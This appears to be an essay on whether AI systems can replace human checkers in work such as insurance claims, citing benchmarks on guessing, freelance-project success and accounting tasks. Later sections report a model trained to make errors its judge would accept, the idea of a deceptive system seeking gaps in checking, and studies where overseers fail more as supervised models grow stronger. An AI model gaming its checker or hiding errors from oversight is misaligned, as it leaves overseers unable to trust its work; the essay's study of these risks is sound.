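An odd result is harder to notice when the checker has a plausible explanation for it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up. Similarly, if a software fault deleted the deduction from every insurance claim, a claims checker could wrongly conclude that storm damage had become more expensive.

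Models vary widely in their ability to stop when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and allows them to say that they don't know. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share on which it guessed. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a share of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

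A model that rarely guesses may pass many more questions to people if it also knows less. Suppose one checker can answer 900 of 1,000 questions and guesses on 59 percent of the rest. It gives 59 wrong answers and passes 41 questions to a person. Another can answer 800 and guesses on 4 percent of the rest, so it gives 8 wrong answers and passes on 192. The second suits an insurer that has people to take those cases, but an insurer that has dismissed them may prefer the first because it seems to need less help. Factual questions are a rough substitute for claims, so the insurer should also plant some claims that nobody could decide from the file and count how many the AI passes to a person.

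Good colleagues also tell people things they didn't ask about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this in tax work, with 1,789 files across 50 invented situations. In one, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale fell through. Surge AI sells data for training and testing AI, so it benefits from showing that models have more to learn, but the example shows how a correct answer can still allow a costly mistake.

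### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent of freelance projects

Staffing decisions based on such failures should take into account how quickly AI has been improving. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and others introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the earlier rate.

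Other tests show similar progress. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports results from 12 junior accountants whom the data company Mercor hired to do simplified but realistic accounting tasks. The accountants scored about 37 percent on average. The best AI models had scored lower than that eighteen months earlier, but Claude Opus 5 got everything right in all 20 of its attempts, taking less than ten minutes each time. On Epoch AI's tasks, the top score rose from 65 percent in October 2026 to 82 percent in November, although no model yet met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because a model could do it, and it now partly automates such chart-making in its own work.

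This progress weakens the case for keeping people just to correct an AI's ordinary mistakes. An AI that makes fewer errors needs less correction, and a more capable AI checker can make better use of call records once it has access to them. An employer that automated a job in 2025 and then reversed the decision might reasonably try again now.

The index is much less informative about unrecorded work, because a freelance project's description covers almost all the work involved. The client writes down what they want, attaches the files and pays for a finished product. The freelancer usually has no colleague's refunds to check and no customer on the phone. A model could complete every project in the index and still not do what Dana did, because nobody had told it to.

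The index also depends on people, who check each result against a professional's. Without them, a client wouldn't know which 41 of every 100 projects were good enough. Early failures were often easy to see. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, 46 percent of failures fell below a professional standard and another 36 percent were incomplete or malformed. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may be hard to spot.

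A company also needs AI to succeed far more than half the time before leaving it to work unsupervised. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ord of how long a software task can be before AI starts to fail at it. At an 80 percent success rate, the limit was about a quarter of what it was at 50 percent. Today's limits are far longer, but a company that wants 99 percent should still expect a much shorter limit than the one reported for 50 percent.

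### Errors that produce no complaint

Reversed AI job cuts are a useful warning for people who plan to rely on very capable AI, because in both cases somebody may remove a check without knowing it existed. But the comparison is misleading if it suggests that mistakes will come to light and the organisation can then correct them.

A company usually reverses a job cut because somebody notices harm. Customers complain when their service stops too early, and Ford's customers bring back faulty trucks. In more advanced work, the people harmed by a subtle error may not recognise it. For example, an AI system analysing a drug trial might handle the patients who dropped out in a way that makes a weak drug look slightly better. Patients who take the drug and don't recover will blame their illness rather than the analysis, so the company won't get the complaints that would lead it to rehire the statistician.

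Training can also make a model's errors harder for the checker to catch. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to make errors its judge would accept. It needed no intention to deceive, because training rewarded whatever got through. A tired handler who copies a total wrongly, by contrast, doesn't choose the mistake Tom is least likely to see. A system trying to deceive would have more reason to find gaps in the checking, and planted errors would then reveal little about how many real ones get through. The closest parallel in an insurance office is fraud, where a forger learns what the insurer checks and avoids it.

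Some evidence about deliberate errors is reassuring. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to misbehave, and debate training overcame the instruction. But an instruction in a prompt may be much easier to train away than a goal acquired during training. Oversight also depends on how capable the overseer is relative to the system it supervises. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others of four oversight games, including debate and a search for sabotaged code. The overseer's success rate fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

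The insurer can also verify an invoice independently, for example by phoning the builder to ask whether he sent it, even months after payment. If an AI system writes a proof or a program that no person can follow, there may be no independent source to ask. Computers can check some proofs step by step, but they can't yet check whether a business plan is wise or a safety assessment has left something out.

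Finally, a company can reverse an AI job cut only if it has people who can do the work. Commonwealth Bank still had its staff, but if an AI system has worked for years beyond what any person can check, the people who might have replaced it will never have learned how.
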